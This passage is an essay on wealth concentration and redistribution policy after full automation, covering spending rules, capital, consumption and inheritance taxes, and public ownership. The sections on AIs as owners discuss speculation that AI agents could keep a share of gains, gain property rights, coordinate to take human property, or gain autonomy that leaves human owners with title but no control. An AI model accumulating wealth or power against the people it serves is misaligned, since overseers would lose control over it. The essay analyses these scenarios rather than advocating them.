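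Trammell and Ho don't find the arrangement entirely reassuring, because a shock or a new deal among the wealthy could end it. By the same reasoning, a society could depend on charity alone if robot owners refused to deal with anyone who didn't donate, and they know of nobody who proposes relying on that.

Today's welfare payments also depend on many of the people who pay now benefiting later. Most pensioners once worked, and most workers expect to be pensioners. Full automation would remove this link, because owners would be paying people who had never worked and whose position they never expected to share. But the payments could be easily affordable. If output per person grew tenfold, a tenth of it would give everyone today's average income.

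However, support doesn't give people political power. The oil monarchies of the Gulf give their citizens generous benefits without letting them choose who rules. People in an automated economy could live far better than we do and still have no way to challenge the families at the top, or to object if the payments stopped.

### Whether governments would respect the fortunes

Mowshowitz doubts that the families would stay at the top for long. If voters kept control while inequality became extreme, he expects they would heavily tax or confiscate the largest fortunes. If voters lost control, whoever replaced them would decide what happened to old property claims. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property law in a world of superintelligent machines to waving an ownership claim written in crayon at the sea.

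Automation would make confiscation more tempting. If a government seizes a factory today, the engineers and managers may leave, and nobody may be left who can run the equipment. Robots would keep working for the new owner. The risk that investors would take their money elsewhere might restrain a government, but less so once it held most of the capital itself.

One reader of *Dos Capital* argued that extreme inequality could make property less secure. Property rights depend on many people thinking the system is worth defending, and people who own nothing have little reason to defend it. An owner with a robotic army wouldn't need their support, but would depend on whoever controlled the army.

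A government's protection is also worth less if another country becomes far stronger. Full automation would stop most poor countries from catching up with rich ones. Natural resources might still help a few, as oil has helped the Gulf states attract American data centres, but foreigners own much of the developing world's resources, including about half of South Africa's. Trammell and Patel cite Tom Davidson's 2025 work for the possibility that the country with the most capital could soon produce more than the rest of the world combined. A country that starts with a quarter of world output and grows 10 percentage points a year faster than the others would reach that point in about 11 years. It could then threaten any country that tried to impose sanctions on it. Families elsewhere would fall behind unless they owned assets there, and its government could take those assets.

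### Whether AIs would become the owners

The blogger Beren Millidge thinks the most likely winners are neither families nor governments. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), he argues against the view that humanity can live off the profits of an AI economy because humans will own everything at the start. Landed aristocrats were in a similar position when the Industrial Revolution began. They held most of the capital and controlled politics, but within 100 to 200 years they were a minor force or irrelevant.

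The aristocrats' capital was land, while the new wealth came from factories, railways and mines, which could grow much faster. Aristocrats could have sold their estates and invested in industry, but the best opportunities were hard to find and often closed to outsiders. Many industrialists began with a small loan and reinvested their profits. They also knew what land was worth to industry, and landowners who knew only farming couldn't charge them its full value as a factory site in rent.

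Millidge expects AI agents to gain on human owners in the same way. They would understand new industries better than human investors and keep some of the profit, and their savings would compound. Suppose people start with all the wealth, and each year AIs keep a fixed share of that year's gains on whatever people own. The table shows how long it would take for people's share of the wealth to fall to half.

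| Share of the gains that AIs keep | Years if total wealth grows 3% a year | Years if total wealth grows 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 2,400 | about 300 |
| 10% | about 240 | about 30 |
| 50% | about 47 | about 6 |

Millidge is right that if a steady share of the gains from growth goes to others, the original owners eventually hold almost none of the total wealth, and that fast growth brings this forward. He underrates how much the size of that share matters. If it were 1 per cent, human families would still own half of everything after ten generations, even with wealth growing by 30 per cent a year. He estimates that existing owners now capture less than half of the value from growth, which suggests that the share going to others is much larger. But today those others are people with a legal right to keep what they earn, whereas a machine's profits go to its owner.

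The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether the law lets AIs own things. Mowshowitz thinks it would be hard for AIs to trade without property rights, and mentions proposals to grant them such rights so that they have a stake in the legal system. If AIs had property rights, he expects they would end up with all the capital, since the best returns would go to AIs instructed to seek them. They might also coordinate to take human property while respecting one another's. Millidge sees little economic reason to build AIs that pursue long-term goals of their own, because an AI that follows instructions is more useful to its owner. He worries that some people will build them anyway, by mistake or out of malice, or that owners will gradually give their AIs more autonomy.

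Competition between owners could produce that last result. In a discussion of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, one commenter observed that the aristocracy was never a single class with a single interest. A landowner could profit by leasing fields to a factory even if landowners as a group lost by it. Similarly, a rich family might give its AI managers more independence to raise its returns, even though human owners as a group would be safer if no family did. The commenter also found a gradual handover to AIs much less troubling if they deserve to inherit the future as human children do.

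Owners could also lose control while keeping their legal title. Shareholders already know much less about a company than its managers do, and Millidge expects the difference to grow when AIs run firms in industries that people barely understand. A family might then legally own a tenth of the world but approve whatever its managers recommended.

### What private dynasties would need

For families to keep their power for generations, their AIs would have to follow instructions and keep little or nothing of what they earn. The families, or advisers they could trust, would have to understand the businesses well enough to replace a bad manager. They would also need a government that was strong enough to defend enormous holdings against thieves, rivals and foreign armies but never used that strength to seize the holdings itself.

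A government that protects large fortunes from confiscation is most plausible when many owners share control of it and none can dominate the rest. Each owner has a reason to oppose confiscation, since any of them could be next. Eighteenth-century Britain was roughly like this. Landowners filled Parliament and used it to protect their estates, but when Peter Thellusson's trust threatened to outgrow every other fortune, they changed the law to stop others from copying it.

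An oligarchy of this kind could last a long time, though its members would not let wealth compound unchecked. The most patient family would keep gaining on the others until they saw it as a threat, and they would still have enough votes to act against it.

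## Minimum spending rules

Careless heirs have broken up many fortunes, but a careful family may never produce one, and a strict trust may prevent a careless heir from spending the money. A minimum spending rule would instead require owners by law to spend at least a set fraction of their wealth, each year or over a lifetime. The United States has imposed one on charitable foundations since 1969, and Trammell and Patel suggest extending it to individuals.

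### How much an owner would have to spend

If an owner earns a return r on a fortune and spends a fraction s of it every year, the fortune grows at r − s. The owner's share of all wealth stops growing once r − s is no higher than g, the growth rate of total wealth. The rule therefore has to require

s ≥ r − g

If a foundation earns a 7 per cent return and total wealth grows by 3 per cent a year, a minimum payout of 4 per cent is enough to stop the foundation's share of total wealth from rising. With a 30 per cent return and 20 per cent growth, the minimum has to be 10 per cent. A foundation that paid out only 5 per cent would then grow 5 percentage points a year faster than total wealth.

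If everyone earns the same return and nobody earns wages, each person's wealth grows at that return minus the fraction they spend. An owner who spends a smaller fraction than other people will hold a growing share of total wealth until the law makes that owner spend as large a fraction as they do. A high return therefore doesn't by itself make a 5 per cent rule ineffective.

| Return | Fraction of wealth that others spend | Growth of others' wealth | Minimum needed | Owner's growth gap under a 5% rule |
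|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 4% | 3% | 4% | −1 point |
| 30% | 2.5% | 27.5% | 2.5% | −2.5 points |
| 30% | 10% | 20% | 10% | +5 points |
| 30% | 15% | 15% | 15% | +10 points |

Trammell and Patel call a 5 per cent minimum "close to meaningless" if returns rise to many times that level. They are right if people keep spending half their income, which at a 30 per cent return would be 15 per cent of their wealth. But if people spend 2.5 per cent of their wealth whatever it earns, a foundation paying out 5 per cent would grow more slowly than they do. Nobody knows which is more likely, so a legislature would do better to tie the minimum to measured growth than to fix a number in advance.

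### The American rule for foundations

By the early 20th century American foundations paid no tax on their investment income, and from 1917 donors could deduct gifts to them. But foundations didn't have to give away any set amount. A Treasury study found that over 9 per cent of foundations paid out 1 per cent or less of their assets in 1962 (Clotfelter, 1985, *Foundations*). Some may have been hoarding, while others may have held company shares that paid small dividends.

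In a 1965 report, the Treasury rejected the charge that foundations had become dangerous concentrations of power, as Billitteri (2005) recounts in *Money, Mission, and the Payout Rule*. It still wanted an annual payout, because the tax deduction made little sense if the money never reached a charity. The Tax Reform Act of 1969 required foundations to pay out their investment income or 6 per cent of their assets, whichever was greater. The Senate rejected a proposal to limit foundations' lives to 40 years.

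Legislators settled on 6 per cent by assuming that foundations would earn 8 per cent and lose 2 per cent to inflation, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Private Foundations and the 5 Percent Payout Rule* (2023). This is the break-even formula, except that it subtracts inflation instead of the growth of total wealth. Under those assumptions, a foundation that paid out 6 per cent would keep its purchasing power indefinitely, but its share of a growing economy would shrink.

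The Treasury also had to adjust the percentage each year as interest rates and investment yields changed. By 1976 these adjustments had raised it to 6.75 per cent, soon after a stock market crash and high inflation had reduced foundations' assets, and Congress replaced it with a flat 5 per cent. In 1981 Congress dropped the requirement to pay out all income. Either the annual adjustment or the income requirement would have raised the minimum if yields had climbed to 30 per cent. The present rule has no such mechanism, although in 1976 the economist Eugene Steuerle had proposed tying the rate to long-run real returns and recalculating it every few years.

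A foundation with $1 billion in investments must now spend about $50 million a year. Grants to charities, certain administrative expenses, purchases of assets for charitable use, and investments that serve the foundation's charitable purpose all count towards this, according to Chen and O'Rourke's *Private Foundation* (2026). If the foundation spends $10 million on qualifying salaries and offices, it needs to make only $40 million in grants. The cost of overseeing its investments doesn't count, according to Cambridge Associates' *Foundation Annual Investment Pool Returns*. A foundation that spends too little owes a tax of 30 per cent of the shortfall, and another 100 per cent if it doesn't make up the difference after a warning, according to the IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income*.

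Foundations have an extra year to make up any shortfall, which weakens the rule when assets grow quickly. If investments gain 30 per cent in a year, a payment of 5 per cent of their old value is 3.8 per cent of the new one. *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026) found that the Lilly Endowment, now the largest American foundation, paid out 3 per cent in 2024, after demand for weight-loss drugs had helped to more than double its assets since 2022. The report attributes underpayment in general to weak enforcement and clever accounting, but the delay may explain part of Lilly's.

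### How foundations behave around 5 per cent

Most large foundations treat the minimum as a target. Among the 144 with more than $1 billion, the median payout in 2024 was 5.1 per cent. In a survey by the research organisation Candid, 142 of 288 foundations reported paying between 5 and 5.4 per cent in 2025, and the median had been 5 per cent for five years, as Sato (2026) reports in *Foundation giving is up*. The average was higher, at about 7 per cent, because some foundations give away far more. (Only 8 per cent of the foundations that Candid contacted replied.)

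Steuerle thought the wealthiest foundations were partly worried about slipping down the list of the richest if they gave more and the others didn't. Billitteri adds that many trustees come from business and see their main duty as conserving the assets. Trammell's remark that foundations usually spend their money needs some qualification, because the biggest ones spend roughly what the law requires.

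At ordinary returns, the 5 per cent payout rule has been enough to keep old foundations from outgrowing the economy. Billitteri cites a study by Deep and Frumkin of 290 foundations over 25 years, which earned 7.6 per cent a year on average and paid out just under 5. Without new gifts, their assets would have grown by less than 3 per cent a year before inflation, much more slowly than the American economy did in the late 20th century. In the late 1990s, however, assets at nearly 3,800 foundations grew by 13 per cent a year over six years, and investment returns accounted for about three-quarters of the growth. The rule did little to slow them during that stock market boom, and full automation might produce higher returns for much longer.

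Some foundations meet the minimum without passing much money to working charities. They can give to a donor-advised fund, an account at a sponsoring charity from which the donor recommends later grants. The gift counts towards the minimum immediately, but the law sets no deadline for spending it. This seems uncommon, since fewer than 2 per cent of foundations report using such funds, according to the accounting firm PKF O'Connor Davies (2026).

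The Musk Foundation has used several of these methods. The Economist's *Elon Musk's foundation is opaque, miserly and self-serving* reports that it sent almost a tenth of the $1 billion it gave away between 2020 and 2024 to a donor-advised fund sponsor, and relied on the extra year in each of the last four years on record. Of its $474 million in gifts in 2024, about $370 million went to another Musk-backed nonprofit, which is building up a school in Texas. Observer's *Why Tech’s Richest Founders Keep Their Billion-Dollar Foundations Offline* (2026) reports that this nonprofit spent less than $1 million in a year, by its own account, and had nearly $780 million in net assets. The school may eventually use the money, but for now the gift has only moved it between Musk's institutions.

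Canada has a similar rule with fewer tax-year complications, but it covers registered charities in general, not only private foundations. They must spend 3.5 per cent of the first C$1 million of property they don't use in their work, and 5 per cent of anything above that. Germany's tax code bases its rule on income instead. Charities must generally spend what they receive within two years after the year it arrives, though they can add up to a third of their net investment income to reserves. If a German foundation's whole return came as interest and dividends, it would have to spend at least 4.7 per cent of its assets at a 7 per cent return and 20 per cent at a 30 per cent return, with no change in the law. But it could avoid most of this spending by owning companies that reinvest their profits, because a rising share price isn't income it has to spend.

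### Extending the rule to individuals

Trammell and Patel propose that governments could impose a spending requirement on individuals too, so that the wealth of people inclined to save a great deal can't outgrow everyone else's. They note that a government wouldn't have to call this a tax, but that if it confiscates whatever an owner fails to spend, the rule is in effect "a somewhat ham-fisted 100% tax on saving above some bar".

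Suppose an owner has $10 billion, earns 30 per cent and must spend 10 per cent of the fortune each year. Of the $3 billion in income, the owner must spend $1 billion and can save the other $2 billion. If the owner spends only $200 million, the state takes the remaining $800 million. The fortune ends the year at $12 billion either way. A 10 per cent wealth tax that refunds every dollar the owner spends, up to the amount due, would have the same effect.

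The refund is the main weakness if the aim is to help people who own little. The spender's share of wealth stops growing, but most of the money goes to other owners of machines, and families with no capital get nothing. American foundations at least have to spend on charitable purposes.

The other version works over a lifetime, through a cap on inheritances. Owners could save as much as they liked, but they would have to use up or give away anything above the cap before they died. This requires no yearly accounts, but it allows a lot of compounding before the cap applies. If an owner's wealth grows 5 points a year faster than everyone else's for 50 years, the ratio of their wealth to everyone else's rises about 12-fold. If owners stopped dying, the cap would never apply. Trusts don't die either, so a legislature would need a yearly rule for them or a limit on how long they last. A cap set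 in dollars would also tighten as total wealth grew. If total wealth grew by 20 per cent a year, a $10 million cap would be worth a tenth as much relative to it after about 13 years.

Trammell and Patel also raise the idea of a maximum spending rate, which might be necessary to stop poorer households from permanently running down the assets they and their heirs will live on. Social Security is a limited precedent, since Americans can't draw their pensions while they are young. For a household with no other income, the break-even formula gives the most it can spend without losing its share of total wealth. With $200,000, a 7 per cent return and 3 per cent growth, that is $8,000 a year. Spending $14,000 would preserve the $200,000, but the household's share of total wealth would shrink. At a 30 per cent return, the same household could spend $60,000 a year without reducing its capital.

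A maximum spending rule would therefore be cruel at ordinary returns unless the government also paid people an income, and it would do nothing for the quarter of Americans with no net wealth. It would also need a ban on borrowing against future income, so that people couldn't spend that income early, which is also why American trusts use spendthrift clauses.

### What would count as spending

Any minimum for individuals needs a definition of spending, and owners would look for purchases that qualify without making them poorer. Trammell and Patel mention research and development as an example. A beach house or a painting raises the same problem, because its buyer still owns something valuable. Counting only the yearly rental value would fix this, but a tax office would then have to estimate the rent on every house, jet and painting that a billionaire owns.

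Gifts are harder to write rules for. If they don't count as spending, the law pushes owners towards luxury and away from charity. If they do, two friendly dynasties could give each other $1 billion every year and both would comply. Congress anticipated a similar problem with foundations, and a grant from one private foundation to another generally doesn't count towards the required payout. The Musk case suggests that foundations still have a lot of room to avoid the rule, and families would probably have more, because they have many more relatives and friends than foundations have sister organisations.

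The required amount also depends on how the fortune is valued. American foundations value traded shares monthly, but a private company has no daily price. Under a 10 per cent rule, an owner who persuades the authorities that such a company is worth half its true value has to spend only 5 per cent of the true value. Even with an honest valuation, a founder whose whole fortune is in one firm that pays no dividends would have to sell shares or borrow every year to meet the minimum.

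A minimum spending rule that worked would slow growth, because growth in a fully automated economy comes from reinvestment. Suppose thrifty owners hold 40 per cent of all wealth and spend 2 per cent of their wealth a year, everyone else spends 10 per cent of theirs, and wealth earns an annual return of 30 per cent. Total wealth grows by 23.2 per cent in the first year, and faster after that as the thrifty owners' share rises. If the law makes the thrifty owners spend 10 per cent as well, growth falls to 20 per cent a year, and after ten years the economy has about 27 per cent less wealth than it would have had without the rule.

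In the same example, a regulator who subtracted 23.2 from 30 would set the minimum at 6.8 per cent. The thrifty owners' wealth would still grow faster than everyone else's, because their own saving had raised the growth figure. For very large owners, g therefore has to be the growth of other people's wealth. Owners could also move abroad to escape the rule, as they can with taxes on capital.

### Power now or power later

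Political spending is the most awkward kind to classify. A 5 per cent minimum would require American billionaires together to spend roughly 25 times as much each year as the whole 2024 federal campaign cost. Most of the money would presumably go on other things, but an owner who has to spend it anyway loses nothing by choosing candidates, newspapers and think tanks over luxuries.

Forcing owners to spend could therefore lead them to use their influence sooner. Whether that is worse than letting them hoard depends on how long the influence lasts. Money that a family spends on a losing candidate is gone, while the same money left to compound could have paid for a larger campaign in every later election. Laws last longer, and every owner subject to a minimum would want it repealed. Raising even the modest American minimum faces strong opposition. In *Will New Laws Force More Payout?*, DeVaan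 and Collins, who worked on *Gilded Giving 2026*, say they think lobbying by established foundations and the sponsors of donor-advised funds will block any increase soon. Campaigners such as Abigail Disney want to add only about a percentage point, according to AP's *Marguerite Casey Foundation plans to give at least $50M annually*.

A legislature could refuse to count political spending, or gifts to any organisation the owner controls, toward the minimum. The US Tax Reform Act of 1969 already restricts foundations' political activity and bars most dealings between a foundation and its major donors. It also generally stops a foundation and those donors from together holding more than 20 per cent of a company's voting shares. Spending rules don't limit control of companies in this way, because a family can spend the minimum and still run a company by keeping its voting shares.

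A break-even minimum also preserves whatever inequality exists when it takes effect. A family that owned a tenth of the world's wealth on that day could obey the rule for centuries and still own a tenth. To shrink the family's share, the law would have to require spending more than r − g. If it required 2 percentage points more, the share would halve about every 35 years.

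## Taxes on capital and inheritance, and public ownership

A spending rule can stop a dynasty's wealth from outgrowing everyone else's, but it leaves most of the capital with the same owners and gives little to people who have none. Taxes and public ownership could do more. Some of these policies would slow the growth of the largest fortunes, others would only share the income from them, and a few would change who controls the machines.

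### A flat tax on spending

A flat consumption tax takes the same percentage of whatever anyone buys, and the government can pay the money back in equal lump sums. At a rate of 100 per cent, a $10 meal costs $20, and an owner with $1 million can buy goods worth $500,000 today. Invested at 5 per cent for ten years, the $1 million grows to $1.63 million and buys goods worth $814,000. Waiting buys 63 per cent more, the same gain as without the tax, so the tax gives the owner no reason to save less.

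Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, prove that for people without wages, a consumption tax is equivalent to a one-off levy on the wealth they already have. A tax at rate τ takes the fraction τ/(1 + τ) of that wealth, so a 100 per cent rate takes half. They calculate that a rate of about 37.5 per cent would replace all current American taxes. If nobody worked, a high enough rate could bring everyone's consumption close to equal, though evasion would limit this in practice.

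Even so, Trammell and Patel point out that ownership of capital would still become completely concentrated in the limit. Suppose two families each earn 5 per cent a year on their wealth, and one spends 0.5 per cent of its wealth a year, tax included, while the other spends 2.5 per cent. The tax reduces what their spending buys, but their fortunes still grow by 4.5 and 2.5 per cent. Once the thrifty family owns practically everything, it spends a tenth of its income, and half of that goes in tax. Everyone else lives on that revenue, which is 5 per cent of the economy's income. The revenue grows along with the fortune, so people might live well, but they would own almost no capital.

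Trammell and Patel therefore want a tax code that takes a larger fraction of lifetime resources from richer people. They measure this by the present value of a person's future taxes, the sum needed today to pay them all. A flat consumption tax that takes half of a thrifty billionaire's lifetime resources takes the same fraction from a shopkeeper with savings. A yearly tax on large fortunes takes a larger fraction from the billionaire. If the thrifty family pays 2 per cent of its wealth a year, its fortune grows by 2.5 per cent, no faster than the other family's. It pays $4 in tax for every $1 it spends, so the tax takes 80 per cent of its lifetime resources.

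Governments could also tax consumption at rates that rise with spending. Trammell and Patel consider this roughly equivalent to taxing capital, because people eventually spend what they invest. But the rich could put off spending until a government with lower rates came to power, and a dynasty that never spent its wealth would never pay the tax. The tax also would not spread control of the machines, because that requires transferring the capital itself.

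### What a yearly capital tax costs

Economists usually advise against taxing the ordinary return on capital because the loss compounds. A 40 per cent tax on capital income cuts a 5 per cent return to 3 per cent, and money invested for 30 years then buys 44 per cent less than it would untaxed. The same tax cuts a 30 per cent return to 18 per cent, and the loss over 30 years is 95 per cent.

Taxing capital would also slow growth for longer than it does now. Growth in rich countries comes mainly from labour-saving technology, so lower saving makes them poorer without permanently slowing their growth. When capital drives growth, lower saving reduces the growth rate itself. If a tax takes 2 per cent of all wealth a year, people spend the proceeds, and growth falls from 20 per cent to 18, the economy is 57 per cent smaller after 50 years than it would have been. Giving poor households capital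 instead of cash would recover some of the lost growth, but Trammell and Patel expect any continual redistribution to slow growth if the wealth of the rich grows fastest. They would accept slower growth, since they see almost no other way to contain inequality.

Korinek and Lockwood would use a capital tax only if something kept the consumption tax too low. They make an exception for an economy in which most output never reaches human buyers, either because AI systems own the capital and use it for their own purposes or because a few owners reinvest nearly everything. A consumption tax would then raise almost nothing. For this case, they treat the capital as a growing tree and ask how much of it people should harvest each year.

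In the simplest version of their model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 per cent of the capital a year. If people dislike uneven consumption more strongly, and the capital would otherwise grow by 20 per cent a year, the best rate is about 11 per cent. The capital would still grow by about 7 per cent a year, and its owners would keep control of it.

### When workers pay the tax

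Albrecht objects that a capital tax could hurt the people it is supposed to help. He assumes that savers will spend their money if they can't get a certain return after tax. If so, a tax rise shrinks the capital stock until machines are scarce enough to earn that return again. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, so their wages fall.

In the earlier example with 30 per cent depreciation, accumulation stopped at 7.7 units of capital per worker, where capital earned 34 per cent, enough to cover depreciation and the 4 per cent that savers required. If the government takes 20 per cent of the net return, capital has to earn 35 per cent to leave savers with their 4 per cent. The stock then settles at 6.25 units per worker and the wage falls by 7 per cent. The tax raises only 90 cents for every dollar that workers lose in wages, so they end up worse off even if they receive all the revenue.

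The easier it is to replace workers with machines, the more firms cut back on capital when it becomes more expensive. Albrecht concludes that the features of AI that drive inequality in Trammell and Patel's account also make capital taxes bad for workers. A worldwide agreement to tax capital would not change this, because savers could still avoid the tax by saving less.

But the objection weakens as wages become a small part of income. The table compares the wage with what a 20 per cent tax on net capital income would raise in the economy with 10 per cent depreciation, where accumulation never stops. Both are in units of output per worker.

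| Capital per worker | Wage | Revenue from the tax |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 2.75 | 3.50 |
| 10,000 | 25.25 | 305 |

Tax revenue per worker equals the wage at about 60 units of capital per worker, when labour's share of output is about 11 per cent. Beyond that point, people who received the revenue would come out ahead even if the tax eliminated their wages. The tax would still slow accumulation, so later payments would be smaller than they could have been.

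The objection also depends on how savers respond. Owners who want capital for its own sake, or who save nearly everything out of caution, might hardly reduce their saving. As long as labour still earns a large share of income, governments can keep taxing wages and subsidising low-paid work, as Albrecht prefers.

### Capital that goes elsewhere

Owners can also avoid a tax by investing in another country. They rarely move a factory, but they can let it wear out and build the next one abroad. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. The investor then puts all new investment in the other. At a 5 per cent return, it takes around a decade for the low-tax country to have twice as much capital as the high-tax one, but at a 100 per cent return it takes a year. Fast depreciation speeds this up. If equipment loses 30 per cent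 of its value a year, only about a third of the capital left behind remains after three years.

Because automated factories need no local workers, they could also operate in more places, perhaps even in international waters or space, where no government has jurisdiction. Countries competing for this investment would have to keep their tax rates lower than they do today.

A worldwide tax would solve the problem if governments could enforce it. In 2010 the United States got Switzerland to abandon banking secrecy by threatening a 30 per cent tax on payments to foreign banks that failed to report American account holders. Sanctions like this work because tax havens have small economies. A haven full of robot factories might outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel hope AI will help governments catch cheats quickly and make credible threats, but call this hope "tenuous".

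Most evidence from existing taxes is about where owners live. One study of wealth taxes found that each extra percentage point of tax drives away about 2 per cent of the richest residents. In California, about $540 billion, or 30 per cent of the state's billionaire wealth, left the state's reach before the vote on its billionaire tax, according to a Stanford estimate reported by CBS News. Leaving a state is much easier than leaving a country, which probably explains much of the difference between the two figures.

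### Inheritance taxes and grants at birth

An inheritance tax should reduce saving by less than a yearly tax on capital would. People seem to care less about their heirs' spending than about their own, and part of what they leave is money they had kept in case they lived longer. Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances heavily and subsidise small ones, perhaps starting with a grant to every baby.

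Suppose everyone receives $200,000 and keeps 40 per cent of anything they inherit. Someone whose parents leave nothing has $200,000, and someone who inherits $10 million has $4.2 million, or 21 times as much. Anyone who inherits less than about $333,000 gains from the scheme. Unlike a cash income, the scheme gives people without rich parents some capital, though they could lose it by spending too much.

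An inheritance tax reduces a fortune only when its owner dies. If the tax rate is t and a death occurs every N years, the tax lowers the fortune's average growth rate by −ln(1 − t)/N a year, where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Tax rate | Growth lost a year with a death every 30 years | With a death every 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.7 points | 0.9 points |
| 70% | 4.0 points | 2.0 points |
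| 90% | 7.7 points | 3.8 points |

If couples have two children and fortunes are inherited every 30 years, a 45 per cent inheritance tax cancels a growth gap of 2 percentage points. A gap of 12 points, which the earlier savers reached at a 30 per cent return, would require a tax of 97 per cent. Longer lives weaken the tax further. It would also miss fortunes held in trusts unless the law taxed trusts at regular intervals.

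### Land and other things nobody can make

A tax on land avoids the two main drawbacks of taxing capital, because landlords can't produce less land or take it abroad. But it can't raise more than the land earns. If a field would rent for at most $1,000 a year and the tax on it is $1,200, nobody will want to own it. Natural resources bring in only about 5 per cent of world income, so that is the most a tax on those earnings could raise. American taxes now raise about 25 per cent of the country's income.

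Taxing city land could raise more revenue, because people and businesses pay to be near one another. Trammell and Patel expect this extra revenue to disappear if capital becomes perfectly mobile. A land tax would become far more powerful if resource owners eventually received most income.

Korinek and Lockwood also suggest taxing other things in fixed supply, such as radio spectrum, orbital slots for satellites and unique datasets, as well as monopoly profits. Things in fixed supply are hard to tell apart from things that people can make or find. A heavy tax on known rare-earth deposits, for instance, might discourage companies from looking for new ones. Such taxes would share out some of the income from capital without slowing the growth of machines, but fortunes invested in machines would keep compounding.

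### A simulated wealth tax

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models 2,000 households over 600 periods while machines take over up to 95 per cent of tasks. In the simulation, the Gini coefficient for wealth settles at about 0.63 without any government. An income tax that pays for a basic income lowers it only to 0.58, while a wealth tax lowers it to about 0.15.

Nearly all of the fall in the Gini comes from the first percentage point of tax. A 1 per cent tax cuts the Gini to 0.19 and a 2 per cent tax cuts it to 0.15. At rates of 3 and 5 per cent, it is about 0.17. The model allows for avoidance and for wealth moving abroad at 2 per cent of household wealth per point of tax. At a 5 per cent rate, households hold 7.6 per cent of their wealth offshore, and including that wealth barely changes the Gini.

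Several assumptions make the tax look more effective. In the model, the state takes part of the payment in company shares at book value, so nobody has to sell in a hurry and share prices never fall. Governments that tax enough gradually acquire a majority stake in the country's capital. Wossnig calls the estimated effect an upper bound on what a real tax would achieve.

The model also offers little evidence about dynasties after full automation. It sets the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 0.6, so workers remain necessary and ordinary households can buy shares out of their wages. It also replaces 2 per cent of households in each period with new ones that have little wealth, so an average fortune lasts only 50 periods. Without wages or that turnover, a 1 per cent tax would have to counteract much more concentration of wealth.

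Wossnig also considers a country that imports its AI, assuming that foreign owners charge licence fees worth about 13 per cent of its output. If the fees go untaxed, the owners reinvest them and come to hold about 70 per cent of the country's capital, and a wealth tax on residents would not apply to them. A 10 per cent levy on AI revenue earned in the country reduces their share to about half. The 70 per cent figure is an extreme, since owners who took all their fees home instead would end up with almost none of the capital. Levies on AI revenue can provoke retaliation, and Canada has repealed its digital tax under American pressure.

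### What legislatures and voters decided in 2026

In France, campaigners want a "Zucman tax", named after the economist Gabriel Zucman, that would set a minimum tax of 2 per cent a year on fortunes above €100 million. The National Assembly rejected it on 16 October (Boursorama, *Budget : l'Assemblée rejette la taxe Zucman sur les "ultrariches"*, 2026), and the Senate's right-wing and centrist majority did the same in November (Jacquot, *Budget 2027 : le Sénat écarte à nouveau la taxe Zucman*, 2026). Both chambers also refused to restore the country's old wealth tax.

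A 2 per cent wealth tax would take 40 per cent of the income from a fortune that earns 5 per cent, but only 7 per cent of the income from one that earns 30 per cent. Timbeau (2026), in *Why and How Should the Richest Be Taxed?*, raises the more immediate problem that a wealth tax discourages the owners of a private company from selling shares to outsiders, because the company has no clear value until they do. He would instead tax all capital gains when the owner sells an asset, gives it away or leaves it to heirs.

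Taxing gains only at the end would make valuation easier, but it would let fortunes compound untaxed for decades. Suppose $1 billion grows by 7 per cent a year for 50 years. A 30 per cent tax on the whole gain at the end would leave $20.9 billion, while the same rate on each year's gain would leave $10.9 billion.

Bloomberg's *Dutch Lawmakers Back Controversial Bill, Threatening Coalition* reports that lawmakers in the Netherlands narrowly approved raising the tax on returns from assets above €60,000 from 36 to 38.5 per cent. They also voted to crack down on "paper gifts", which let parents avoid inheritance tax by legally giving money to their children without handing it over. The change threatened to bring down the government. Yet for a fortune earning 5 per cent a year, the higher rate reduces annual growth by only about an eighth of a percentage point.

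California voters rejected a billionaire tax, which was losing by 52.8 to 47.2 per cent when the Associated Press confirmed its defeat, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (2026). The union behind the tax had offered in June to cut the rate from 5 per cent to 2, but Governor Newsom's office refused to support it. The union says it will try again in 2028, but the ban on new taxes on financial assets that voters approved in the same election is an obstacle.

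Taxes on high incomes fared much better. WFTV reports that Colorado's voters approved a rate of 8.4 per cent on income above $1 million, and that legislatures in Hawaii, Maine and Rhode Island passed new taxes on million-dollar incomes. These taxes do little to slow the growth of the largest fortunes, because founders owe no income tax on the rise in their shares' value until they sell.

### Cash, public funds or shares for everyone

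Governments that raise the money must decide what to give people. Trammell and Ho compare the main proposals by how much control each gives citizens over capital. Universal basic income pays everyone cash. A sovereign wealth fund is a pool of investments that the state owns on the public's behalf. Norway's fund pays for public services, while Alaska's pays residents a dividend. Universal basic capital gives people shares or other assets of their own.

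| Arrangement | Who votes as shareholder | If a firm moves abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Private owners | Payments depend on what the government can still tax |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state | The state still receives dividends |
| Universal basic capital | Citizens, if their shares carry votes | Citizens still receive dividends |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Citizens, who can also stop the machines | Citizens can still shut down their machines |

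A kill switch in this sense is a device that lets citizens shut down or even destroy machines that belong to them. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and that a badly designed version would put critical infrastructure at immense risk. It is useful as a thought experiment because it doesn't rely on a court or a government to enforce the citizens' rights.

People given cash could buy as much control as they wanted. The case for giving them capital instead is that many would save too little, and that widespread ownership also protects others from a few owners gaining too much power. A large public fund could also invest in private companies that are closed to small savers. Trammell and Patel suggest widening access in other ways, by letting some banks invest deposits more freely or by making it cheaper for fast-growing firms to list their shares.

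An article in The Economist, republished by Mint, argues that public shareholdings resemble a well-designed corporation tax, since both give citizens a stake in company profits. With a tax, the government does not have to guess which companies will succeed. Owning shares avoids disputes over which country may tax a company, because the government receives dividends no matter where the company books its profits.

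In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) find that universal basic capital is the only policy they survey that changes who owns assets, while the others share out the income from them. In their framework, a capital tax whose revenue is shared equally reduces the Gini coefficient for income in proportion to the tax rate. A 56 per cent tax would lower a Gini of 0.95 to about 0.42, the current figure for American incomes before redistribution. Wealth would be as concentrated as before, and its owners would have reason to lobby for smaller payments.

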